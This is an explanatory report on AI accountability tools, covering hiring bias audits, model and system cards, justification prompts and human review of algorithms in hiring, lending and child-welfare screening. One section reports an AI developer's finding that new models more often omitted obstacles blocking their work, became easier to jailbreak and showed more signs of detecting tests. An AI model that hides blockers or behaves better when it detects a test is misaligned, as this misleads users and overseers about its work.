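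Missing data would make even a clear improvement hard to interpret. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low the ratios could be if all those applicants belonged to the group in question and the tool had rejected them. In that worst case, 70% of the ratios would fall below 0.80. If those applicants instead had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, 28% could fall below 0.80.

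Legal pressure may be weakening too. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) note in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that a 2025 presidential order put the legal theory behind adverse impact under federal scrutiny, with unclear consequences. If fewer adverse impact cases succeed, employers will risk less by publishing a bad ratio, but they will also have less reason to fix the tool.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, concluded that the law "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer. Its interviews with practitioners, and its count of only about 20 employers with published audits, are good evidence about the auditing system but weaker evidence about hiring, because they don't include a comparison of who got jobs before and after the law. The indirect defence therefore remains possible, but the only evidence for it is a few changes in what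 organisations do, and there is no evidence of changes in who gets hired.

### Weak enforcement and weak design

Some of the law's problems would remain even if the city caught every violation. For example, the law lets auditors combine data from several employers, including data on different kinds of job. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs, and a tool selects 60% of the men and 40% of the women for one job, and the reverse for the other. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.67, but the combined ratio is 1.00.

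Bommasani and colleagues found a similar effect in 4.2 million real applications screened by the vendor pymetrics. Across all jobs, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when positions were examined separately, 10.6% of those with enough data showed adverse impact on Black applicants. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The findings show a weakness in the audit method rather than an effect of the law, because the data end in 2022, before enforcement began.

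The table separates the problems that better enforcement could solve from those that require a different law or different rules.

| Problem | Would better enforcement solve it? |
|---|---|
| Complaints do not reach the right agency | Yes |
| The city misses faults in published audits | Yes |
| An employer wrongly decides that the law does not apply | Partly: the city could inspect how the employer uses the tool, but small changes in weighting would still take it outside the law |
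| An employer hides a bad audit | Partly: inspections could find it, but publishing may still cost more than the fine |
| Combined data hide a skew in one job | No: the rules allow it |
| An employer keeps using a tool with a low ratio | No: the law requires only publication |

Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Like Gerchick and colleagues, they also want a central public collection of audits, which would make missing and altered reports easier to spot. Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio, which would attach consequences to the audit results. The minimum would have to apply to each job separately, because the pymetrics software's combined figures would have met a minimum of 0.80.

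## Model cards, system cards and written justifications

A bias audit of a hiring tool covers one narrow question. Most AI documentation is broader and falls into two groups, which could reduce harm in quite different ways. Some documents describe a system, usually before anyone relies on it. Others explain a single decision, such as why a caseworker stopped a payment or why a doctor prescribed a drug.

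The best-known form of documentation is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. It describes how developers trained one AI model, how the model performed in tests, what it is for and where it is likely to fail. A datasheet gives similar information about a dataset. A system card describes a model as a company releases it, including the safeguards around it. In an impact assessment, an organisation works out whom a system could harm before using it. A register is a public list of the systems an authority uses.

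Documentation helps mainly by informing people who have a decision to make. If a hospital learns from a model card that the developers tested a model only on adults, it can refuse to use the model on children. The children's parents will probably never see the card.

Having to write a justification affects decision-makers while they can still change the decision. They may notice that they don't have a good reason, or may not want a colleague to see that they don't.

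### What developers write down

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In October 2022 it held 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (42.8%) had a model card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so most models without cards were rarely downloaded. The researchers searched each card for keywords to see which sections the developers had filled in.

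| Section of the card | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers write about how they built a model far more often than about where it fails. A keyword search will miss some limitations described under other headings, but the gap between training and the other topics is too large for that to explain. The share of cards with a limitations or evaluation section also fell over time.

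Only 26.9% of the filled-in evaluation sections discussed results, or about 4% of all cards. Developers also tended to report one average for the whole test set, which can hide errors that affect particular groups.

A newer study, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), scored 100 cards from the same platform. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. Roughly 60% named uses the model was not meant for, and about 20% covered interpretability, or how a person can make sense of the model's outputs. The evaluation figure is far higher than the earlier 15.4%, but the two studies chose and scored their cards differently, so the difference can't show a trend.

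Counts like these also depend on which checklist is used. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) notes that three earlier studies of what model cards contain had not compared the cards with AI ethics guidelines. A developer can fill in every heading of a template and still leave out information the guidelines call for.

A more basic problem with public registers is that an authority may not list a system at all. British government departments have to publish records of certain algorithmic tools, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that only 33 had appeared by January. As with New York's missing audits, outsiders cannot tell how many systems should have been listed.

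### Whether anyone acts on a description

Liang and colleagues also tested whether cards affect how much people use a model. They chose 42 popular models that had no card, or one of at most 100 words, and a Hugging Face employee wrote a detailed card for each, taking about 40 minutes per model. The team uploaded the cards in two batches a week apart in November 2022 and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. They did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

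In the first batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, almost the same as the 2.4% in the comparison group. In the second batch of 16, they rose by 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 48%. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have depressed the first result. This is not very convincing, because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and would have affected the comparison models too. With so few models, the difference between the batches seems at least as likely to be due to chance.

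Even a solid rise in downloads would be weak evidence about harm. An honest account of a model's weaknesses should discourage some people from downloading it, which would look like a failure if success were measured by downloads.

In a study published in 2021, Karen Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while they used it for a task. Eleven of them also had a datasheet. They opened it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the other twelve. This is the best evidence that a description can change what its readers notice, though the sample is small and the engineers knew a researcher was listening. The effect might be much weaker under deadline pressure and with a datasheet as thin as most model cards.

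None of these studies measured harm. The section counts measure completeness, the download test measures use, and Boyd recorded what engineers noticed and said, which doesn't show what they would build.

### Accurate figures that mislead

Documentation can also mislead a careful reader because the developer chooses what to measure. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. She tested eight set-ups, which differed in details such as whether the instructions included examples, and measured their accuracy against labels from human coders. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions got different labels from different set-ups. A document that reported only accuracy would therefore make the eight look interchangeable.

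A developer could raise the accuracy figure in a model card, without writing anything false, by excluding disputed questions as too ambiguous to count. Excluding the questions on which Yorke's eight set-ups disagreed raises the main set-up's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%, though no label changes. All eight set-ups agreed on about 908 questions, and their shared label matched the human one on 717 of these (79%) and differed on 191. The main set-up was right on only about 40% of the roughly 290 excluded questions.

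A sentence about human review can be just as uninformative. Yorke applied the same rule to every set-up, that a person would check any output with a confidence score below 0.99. The rule flagged 0.9% of outputs (about 11 questions) in one set-up and 41.0% (about 490) in another. These figures depend on how the software extracted the score, a detail that few readers of a public document would see.

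Yorke analysed 37 UK and EU documents on AI in public services and found that both sets call for testing and oversight, but their reporting rules do not consistently cover answers that change between runs, errors that several set-ups share, or the removal of difficult cases. The EU documents place substantial testing duties on the companies that provide AI systems but let them make important choices about what to measure and what counts as a pass. The UK documents rely more on public bodies to check their own use of AI.

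### A fault that OpenAI found and published

Companies sometimes publish unflattering results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models, released in November 2026, failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who reads such a report may wrongly believe that the job is done. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

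Testing found the fault. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, already had a section on deceptive interactions with users, with one test on coding and another on a broken search tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page headed "Blocker Deception". The company announced the problem and the remedy together, so outside pressure after publication can't have produced the remedy. OpenAI could have run the same tests and added the same instructions without publishing anything. Expecting to report the results may have encouraged it to act, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

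Publishing the system card let other people learn of the finding. Four days later, the newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported it. A business that runs the models in its own software may not get the instructions OpenAI wrote for Codex, so it has a reason to add similar ones. It is not known whether businesses do this, or whether fewer users have come to harm.

OpenAI also disclosed that the new models had become easier to "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring their safety rules) and said it had adjusted what they refuse to do. It reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects test results to become more misleading over time, so he interprets the similar scores on most alignment tests as a sign that safety is getting worse. His worry applies to system cards generally, because a company can report only the faults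 its tests reveal, and a model that behaves better when it detects a test will show fewer faults.

### A written reason for each antibiotic

The strongest evidence for written justifications comes from a trial with no AI in it. Daniella Meeker and colleagues, writing in *JAMA* in 2016, tried to stop doctors and other clinicians from prescribing antibiotics for colds, acute bronchitis and flu, which antibiotics don't help. They recruited 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles and gave all of them some education on the prescribing guidelines. They then randomly assigned each practice to receive none, one, two or all three of the following measures for 18 months:

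- a prompt that suggested other treatments
- a prompt that asked for a written justification
- a regular email comparing the clinician's prescribing with that of the best performers

Prescribing for these illnesses fell from 24.1% of visits to 13.1% in practices with none of the measures, and from 23.2% to 5.2% in practices with the justification prompt. The prompt therefore reduced prescribing by about 7 percentage points beyond the fall that happened anyway, with a confidence interval from about 3 to 9. The emails reduced it by about 5 points. The estimated reduction from the suggested alternatives was also about 5 points, but it was not statistically significant.

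The prompt's design probably explains much of its success. It appeared when the clinician ordered the drug, before the patient received it. The clinician's answer went into the patient's record as an "antibiotic justification note", where colleagues could read it. If the clinician wrote nothing, the record showed "no justification given". Cancelling the order removed the need to write anything, so the easiest response was also the one the guidelines recommended.

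The effect did not last after the prompt was removed. In a follow-up published in 2017, Jeffrey Linder and colleagues found that the prescribing rate in the justification group rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the year after the trial ended, while the control group's rate kept falling. Clinicians seem to have prescribed less because they had to explain themselves, without forming a lasting habit.

These results are about human decisions, so applying them to automated ones takes some care. The guidelines were clear, so the researchers knew how they wanted clinicians' decisions to change. A reviewer of an automated decision has to work out whether the output is right, and writing a justification does not supply missing evidence.

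Requiring written justifications could also strengthen automation bias. The antibiotic prompt made the undesirable choice more work, but an organisation that asks reviewers to explain every override and lets them accept an output with one click makes disagreement more work. To copy the trial, a benefits office would have to ask for a reason whenever a reviewer accepts a decision to stop someone's payments. That would be slower, and no trial of this kind has shown whether it would catch more errors.

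Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend that high-stakes AI systems include a justification field for operators to complete in their own words. They offer no new data on whether this works. Requiring operators to use their own words is sensible but may be hard to enforce, since a chatbot can now draft a convincing reason in seconds.

### Documentation as ritual

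Critics say that documentation easily becomes a ritual that an organisation performs mainly to show that it has performed it. The accounting scholar Michael Power made the general argument in *The Audit Society* (1997), observing that auditors often check an organisation's control procedures instead of the work itself.

Model cards show some signs of this. About 85% of the environmental impact sections that Liang and colleagues found matched templates from automated model-building tools, so in most cases the developer probably didn't write the section. This does little harm when reporting carbon emissions, which software can estimate, and the researchers welcome it. A limitations section produced the same way would be close to worthless. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, for example that the model was "not intended for production".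 Some of these disclaimers are useful, but a developer can add one without testing anything.

Documentation can also hide uncertainty. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "uncertainty laundering" for cases where a poorly supported AI output appears in a polished document without the original uncertainty.

Criticism of this documentation is fairest where a bad or blank document has no consequences. A developer on Hugging Face can leave the limitations section empty and still publish the model. In Canada, by contrast, federal departments must complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they automate a decision. A higher score brings stricter duties, and at the top two of four levels a person must make the final decision. But departments answer the questions themselves, and the stricter duties give them a reason to play down the risks.

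Defenders of documentation are mostly right that no later audit or appeal can succeed without records, but the effect of a missing record depends on who has the burden of proof. In the Amsterdam case, Uber had that burden, so missing records helped the drivers. Where the affected person has to prove that a decision was wrong, a missing record usually protects the organisation.

Lost records limit what an auditor can find out. Yorke's experiment covered 17 set-ups, but the raw outputs were lost when a cloud environment was deleted, and enough data survived to analyse only eight.

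The two sides often have different documents in mind. The criticism that documentation is a ritual applies best to summaries that an organisation writes for outsiders. Someone appealing a decision needs a record, made at the time, of the data the system used, its output and what the reviewer did with that output. Kasneci and Kasneci want a record like this for every action an AI agent takes, including the evidence behind the action, how uncertain the system was and which rule authorised it. Software can save most of this automatically, which makes empty phrases less likely, but the affected person still needs a right to see the record.

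## Hiring and lending professionals checking biased AI advice

An organisation may learn from an audit or a developer's document that its AI system is biased, but keep using it in the hope that staff will correct the bias. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether staff can do this in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). They asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from an AI that used both.

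### Real applicants and real money

Experiments on hiring often use invented candidates, so nobody can say which candidate would have done the job better. Here the researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants and measured how each would perform as an employee and as a borrower. For the job, applicants had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could, and they completed 61 on average. For the loan, they said how much they would repay if they borrowed 100 points that grew to 300. They could choose any amount from nothing to the full 300, and the average was 108.

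They used these results to train two AI models for hiring and two for lending. For each task, the "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" model left out gender and nationality. The interview score came from a short questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence, not an actual interview. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

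The professionals, whom the researchers call deciders, took part in the summer of 2023. Each picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. In most pairs, the applicants differed in either gender or nationality.

One of the 12 choices determined the decider's pay. In hiring, the decider earned 4 points for every sum the chosen applicant had got right, minus a 100-point wage paid to the applicant. In lending, the decider earned whatever the chosen applicant repaid. Hiring an average applicant brought in 144 points, or about €6.20 at €4.30 per 100 points.

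The researchers told deciders with the generic AI that its grades took account of gender and nationality, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. This warning was much more specific than the ones users of a commercial hiring tool are likely to get. The researchers told the other deciders that relying on the fair AI would ensure they did not discriminate. Deciders also saw a table of the AI's preferences, along with its grade for each of an applicant's characteristics and its overall grade for the applicant. They were free to ignore the advice.

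### What the professionals chose

Without AI advice, participants choosing between a man and a woman who were otherwise alike chose the woman about 54% of the time, although 51% of participants had said beforehand that they preferred men. They also tended to favour applicants from their own country.

The fair AI removed the preference for women, and the generic AI turned it into a preference for men, according to Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. But the longer report finds a clear reversal only among male deciders.

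For nationality, the generic AI made deciders less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI made no difference, and German deciders who used it still favoured Germans.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that deciders would follow the fair AI more often than the generic one. Deciders followed the two AIs equally, but not very closely. Even when the AI placed one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. They also rated the two AIs as equally fair, despite what the researchers had told them.

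Deciders had a financial reason to follow the generic AI, as the table of average results shows.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring: sums by chosen applicants | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: sums by recommended applicants | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Lending: points repaid by chosen applicants | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Lending: points repaid by recommended applicants | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

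Participants who decided without AI did no better than chance, and AI advice did not improve their results. They would have earned more by following either AI, and most by following the generic one. Its lead may be exaggerated, because the researchers had trained the models on the results of the same 528 people. Still, an employer who looked only at performance would have preferred the generic model, even though it discriminated.

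### A skew that no single choice reveals

The generic AI's bias was a group-level error. Choosing a man over a woman in any one pair could still be correct, since he may be better at sums.

Suppose biased advice leads a decider to choose the woman in 46% of mixed pairs, when an even-handed decider would choose her in 50%. Over 12 mixed pairs, that is an average of about 5.5 women instead of 6. An even-handed decider would also choose five or fewer women in about 39% of such sessions by chance, so neither the decider nor a manager reviewing the choices could detect the bias from one session. A share of 46% would fall outside the range that chance usually produces only after roughly 600 mixed pairs.

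Unlike most reviewers, these deciders could see the grade for gender on the screen, but the overall grade already included it. To undo its effect, a decider would have had to work out, for every pair, what both overall grades would have been without gender.

Removing gender from the model did this for all pairs at once, which may be why the fair AI reduced gender bias while the deciders' review of the generic AI did not.

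Leaving out an input is a crude remedy, though, because income and education can partly stand in for gender or nationality. AI fairness experts who discussed the study with the researchers questioned whether excluding such traits guarantees fairness. The researchers had first tried a more sophisticated method that reweights the training data, but could not get it to protect gender and nationality at the same time. Accuracy also fell, from about 91% to 85% for the hiring model. An organisation has to check the pooled results, much as a bias audit does, to find out whether a model built this way treats groups equally.

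### Frequent overrides, little oversight

A manager can't tell how well staff review AI advice from how often they override it, whether they reject 45% of the AI's strongest recommendations or agree with it 95% of the time, as Spanish police did with VioGén.

The professionals rejected the generic AI's advice about as often as the fair AI's. Rejecting advice at random weakens an AI's good and bad influence but doesn't remove its bias, and even a small bias adds up over many decisions if it is always in the same direction.

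Deciders also had their own biases. Before the task, they stated which types of applicant they preferred and how much each characteristic mattered to them. Those who favoured women or Italians more strongly chose them more often, and this link was about equally strong with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. Deciders who were free to override the fair AI could therefore reintroduce discrimination. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), an early summary of the project, reports that overseers largely ignored the advice "in line with their discriminatory preferences".

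People show selective adherence when they accept advice that suits them and reject advice that doesn't. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a study in which police officers trusted AI recommendations more when the recommendations confirmed their professional judgment. They interpret their own results in a similar way, but their evidence is weaker than this interpretation suggests. If deciders had used the AI as an excuse to follow their prejudices, those prejudices should have had more influence when an AI was present, but they did not.

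The experiment also tested the researcher T. A. Khan's theory that an unbiased AI could make discrimination worse. Suppose a woman would produce 7 units of work and a man 6, and a prejudiced employer hires the woman only if she is at least 2 units better. With accurate grades from an AI, the employer sees a gap of 1 and hires the man. Without the grades, the employer has to guess, and may overestimate the gap as 3 and hire the woman. The researchers found no sign that an unbiased AI made discrimination worse, but deciders followed the AI so loosely that the experiment was a weak test of the theory.

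In other experiments, people have followed biased or mistaken advice more readily. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a study in which people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose equally across groups. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found that incorrect AI support affected people's judgments of criminal defendants. How closely people follow an AI evidently depends heavily on the task, so the 55% figure is a poor guide to other workplaces.

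### Company interests and personal judgment

After the experiment, the researchers interviewed 13 of the participants, and seven later joined group workshops. All had volunteered, so their answers are better evidence of what reasons people may have than of how common each reason is.

The professionals generally saw their job as representing their employer. Some said they would follow company instructions even if they noticed that the instructions favoured certain kinds of people. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one said. Most did not know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination, particularly by AI.

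This may help explain why the warning about the generic AI had so little effect. It told deciders that the AI might discriminate, but did not instruct them to avoid discrimination even if performance suffered, and their pay depended only on performance. Someone who puts the employer's results first could fully understand the warning and still follow the advice.

Participants also believed that they could judge individual cases better than an AI, especially qualities that come across in an interview. Their choices in the experiment don't support this belief, but they don't refute it either, because participants never met the applicants. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on whether their decisions turned out well.

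The Commission's researchers took up both requests. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient. It recommends guidelines on overriding the AI, giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and continuously monitoring the decisions that people and AI reach together. Monitoring suits the problem best, because group-level errors become visible when decisions are pooled. It would also catch bias that reviewers add to the output of a fair system.

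The full report also recommends that organisations require explanations for overrides and review them. Reviewing overrides could expose a pattern of prejudice, but requiring explanations only for overrides could strengthen automation bias. The researchers did not test any of these proposals.

### More willingness to use an algorithm, slightly worse predictions

Review might still be worthwhile if it made decisions more accurate. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether it does in a study of 292 participants in Switzerland, most of them students. The participants predicted how American school students had ranked in a national maths test, using nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject. They could take an estimate from either a statistical model or another person.

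The researchers selected human estimates that almost matched the model's and told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it first, as a reviewer would.

Participants chose between a model and an equally good human adviser. Those who could not make adjustments chose the model 66% of the time, and the option to adjust raised this by 7 percentage points. It also made people more confident in their predictions (48 versus 41 on a 100-point scale). The result doesn't show how many people would choose a model over their own judgment.

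The adjustments made the predictions slightly worse. The average error was 17.4 percentile points for people who had to submit the estimate unchanged and 18.0 for those who could adjust it. The difference is statistically significant, but so small that few organisations would abandon review because of it.

A more serious problem is that participants adjusted the worst quarter of estimates, which were wrong by at least 26 points, less often than the better ones (60% compared with 64%). When they adjusted one of the worst estimates, they also changed it by less, an average of 9.6 points compared with 11.3. Sele and Chugunova conclude that reviewers failed to act as an "emergency brake".

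This result is less surprising given that the participants saw the same nine facts that the model used. The very large errors probably involved students who had done much better or worse than those facts would suggest, and nothing in the profile could have alerted a reviewer. A teacher who knew the student might have caught the error. California's corroboration requirement addresses this weakness.

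Participants nevertheless wanted people to stay involved. When asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, they answered 75 on average, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Some may value human control for its own sake and accept a small loss of accuracy. Others may not know about the loss, since the researchers gave them no feedback on their predictions.

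### From experiments to real recruitment

The stakes in both experiments were small. In the Commission's study, participants making hiring decisions would have earned about 85 cents more if they followed the generic AI than if they didn't, and those making lending decisions about 43 cents more. A recruiter at work has more at stake, including their own reputation and the risk of a lawsuit against their employer.

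The task was also unusual for professionals. Recruiters rarely have to guess how fast someone can add numbers, so their experience can't have helped much. They had no CVs, and they could not question applicants or reject both people in a pair. No colleague questioned their choices, and they did not learn after each choice whether it was right.

These limits could bias the results in either direction. Real reviewers might be more suspicious of a biased tool because they fear a lawsuit, or less suspicious because of heavy workloads and performance targets. The finding that people cannot see a small skew in a handful of cases seems most likely to carry over to real reviewers, because it depends more on arithmetic than on motivation. Feedback on individual hires would not help them see it, but feedback on hundreds of decisions could.

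One study of real recruitment had a more encouraging result. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between 2023 and 2025. For each job, recruiters could look at a list of candidates recommended by an AI or skip it and search the database themselves. Recruiters who worked alone produced more gender-balanced lists than the AI alone. The most balanced lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched for more candidates.

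Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender, so its recruiters had much less opportunity to act on a preference for men or women than the Commission's deciders did. Jobindex's recruiters could also add people the AI had missed, instead of having to choose between two candidates. Employers could copy both features.

The comparison was not randomised, however. Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on a job's industry and how difficult it seemed, so the jobs in each group may have differed from the start. Kaya also works for Jobindex. The company knows whom its recruiters contacted but not who got the job, so a balanced list may still have led to unbalanced hiring.

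## Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County and the miscalculated scores

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, can check an algorithm's risk score against the caller's account and the family's records, whereas the professionals in the European Commission's experiment had only a short profile of each applicant. For more than a year, a software fault gave many of the staff wrong scores without their knowledge, so researchers could later see whether the staff had followed those scores.

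### From the phone call to the decision

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every allegation of child abuse. County staff can decide whether to investigate other concerns, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, which make up about four-fifths of reports. An investigation may protect a child, but it can also distress a family that has done nothing wrong.

A call screener listens to the caller's report, then searches county databases for the children and adults involved. The databases cover their past contact with child welfare, criminal history and use of behavioural health services, among other things. The work through to the finished report takes 25 to 35 minutes on average, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022).

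The screener also runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county introduced in August 2016. It uses county records to produce a risk score from 1 (lowest) to 20 (highest). The first version estimated each child's chance of being reported again within two years if the county did not investigate, and of entering foster care within two years if it did. Staff saw a single score, the highest for any child in the report on either estimate.

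The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision. If a child's foster-care score was 18 or higher, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", meaning the county should investigate. A supervisor could still decide not to investigate, but had to document the reasons.

### A fault that went unnoticed

The tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of its inputs. The tool could therefore calculate a score as if a parent with a long history of contact with child welfare had none, while the screener could still find the correct history in the databases.

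Most scores were right or nearly right, and on average they were about one point too low. Cheng and Chouldechova say the scoring was fixed in February 2019, but another study treats the scores as correct from the start of 2018.

An ethics board would probably not let researchers give staff false scores about real children, so the accident offered a rare test. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw up to December 2017 with scores recalculated from the correct data. It covered 11,802 reports on which staff had a choice.

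The researchers first checked whether staff were paying attention to the tool. The county investigated about 45% of these reports both before and after the launch, but chose different ones. Among cases with a correct foster-care score of 18 or higher, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

### How staff responded to wrong scores

| What staff saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
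| "Mandatory" label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15, when the correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15, when the correct score was the same or lower | About 30% |

Staff overrode 34% of all mandatory labels and 43% of the mistaken ones, so they followed most of the mistaken labels. The 34% figure includes mistaken labels, so the gap in override rates between correct and mistaken labels is somewhat wider than nine percentage points.

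Screeners did much better when the score was too low. Among cases that should have had the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

A corrected score is only a prediction, so a decision that agrees with it may still be wrong. Outcomes after investigation give some independent support for the screeners' decisions, because investigators do not see the score. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11–15, the county went on to provide services in more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

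De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that staff could identify and override many wrong scores. But a screener who reads the file, forms a view and gives the score only a little weight will also depart more often from scores that don't fit the file, even without noticing an error. This seems the more likely explanation, since the staff did not know about the fault. They made up for it in many cases, but the tool went on producing wrong scores for at least 16 months.

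### Experienced staff did no better

De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that learning to screen calls before the tool existed might have helped staff. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this with 14,475 reports from December 2016 to July 2018. They compared 11 senior screeners, who had worked there before the launch, with 16 junior screeners who started afterwards and 49 temporary staff.

The researchers compared reports with the same displayed score and similar allegations and family characteristics. Staff were about 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low than when it was correct. Outside the mandatory cases, the difference was 14 points for senior screeners and temporary staff, and 15 for junior screeners. The researchers found no evidence that experience made staff better at compensating for the errors.

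Junior screeners followed the score slightly more closely than senior screeners. Each extra point in the displayed score raised the chance of an investigation by about 1.1 percentage points for junior screeners and 0.8 for senior ones. A workforce trained only with the tool might come to depend on it more over time, though these data don't show that happening.

Scores that were too high had much less effect. Staff were only about 4 percentage points less likely to investigate than if the score had been correct, and outside the mandatory cases there was no significant difference. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff would rather investigate needlessly than miss a child in danger. That preference may be reasonable, but it means review gave families little protection from scores that overstated the risk.

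### Racial gaps with and without the staff

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that review made the county's decisions fairer, whereas US judges made decisions less fair by overriding risk scores more harshly for Black defendants. The study compared staff decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated every case with a corrected score of 15 or more.

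| Decision-maker | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Algorithm alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

Staff disagreed with the hypothetical rule in both directions. Of all the Black children in these reports, 22.3% were children whom the rule would have selected but staff decided not to investigate. For white children, the share was 17.6%. Staff also investigated some children whom the rule would have left out. These made up 13.1% of all Black children and, according to the study's totals, 19.5% of all white children. (The paper's text gives 29.5% for the last figure, which does not fit those totals.)

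The algorithm's racial gap is among its largest at a cut-off of 15, but staff decisions had a smaller gap than the algorithm at every cut-off from 10 to 20. A more serious problem is that staff did not see the corrected scores for much of this period. Cheng and Chouldechova found that the displayed scores were more likely to be too high for white families than for Black families. The displayed scores may therefore have had a smaller racial gap than the corrected scores used in the comparison, so some of the improvement could come from the miscalculation rather than the staff's judgment.

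A smaller gap is also not necessarily fairer, because children in one group may face more danger or need more help. The algorithm was better than staff at predicting the outcomes its designers had chosen. But the researchers point out that staff were trying to judge whether a child needed help now, not whether the child would later enter foster care.

Rittenhouse and colleagues (2026) compared the county's decisions before and after the launch and found that the tool reduced the gaps between Black and white children in both investigations and removals from home. An algorithm that would widen a racial gap if it made the decisions alone can apparently help narrow it when staff use it selectively.

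### Why review worked here

The Allegheny case is some of the best evidence that people can sometimes oversee algorithms reliably, though some experts argue that they cannot. The most plausible reason is that staff had independent information. The fault gave the tool wrong inputs but left the databases intact, and staff still had information from the phone call. In the Swiss experiment on students' maths results, by contrast, reviewers saw only the facts the model had used.

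Staff also had time to read the records and authority to disagree with the score. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues describe a workflow in which screeners made their recommendation before running the tool, which should make the score less likely to shape their first impression. Because most errors were small, giving the score some weight usually did little harm.

These researchers also observed and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors in July 2021. The interviews support the point about independent information, as staff complained that the score took too little account of the current allegation. Six of the nine screeners and three of the four supervisors thought the score was too high for families with a long history of using public services and too low for families with little.

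In one case the researchers watched, a family with many earlier reports scored 20, but the child was already in custody, so the screener saw no use in an investigation. In another, a mother of four scored 11, but the screener recommended an investigation because of the alleged drug use and dental problems, an earlier truancy report and the young age of some of the children, none of which would have been enough alone.

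Staff also consulted one another. They worked in cubicles in one room, overheard each other's calls and sometimes recognised a family. This may have helped them catch mistakes, but the researchers did not measure this.

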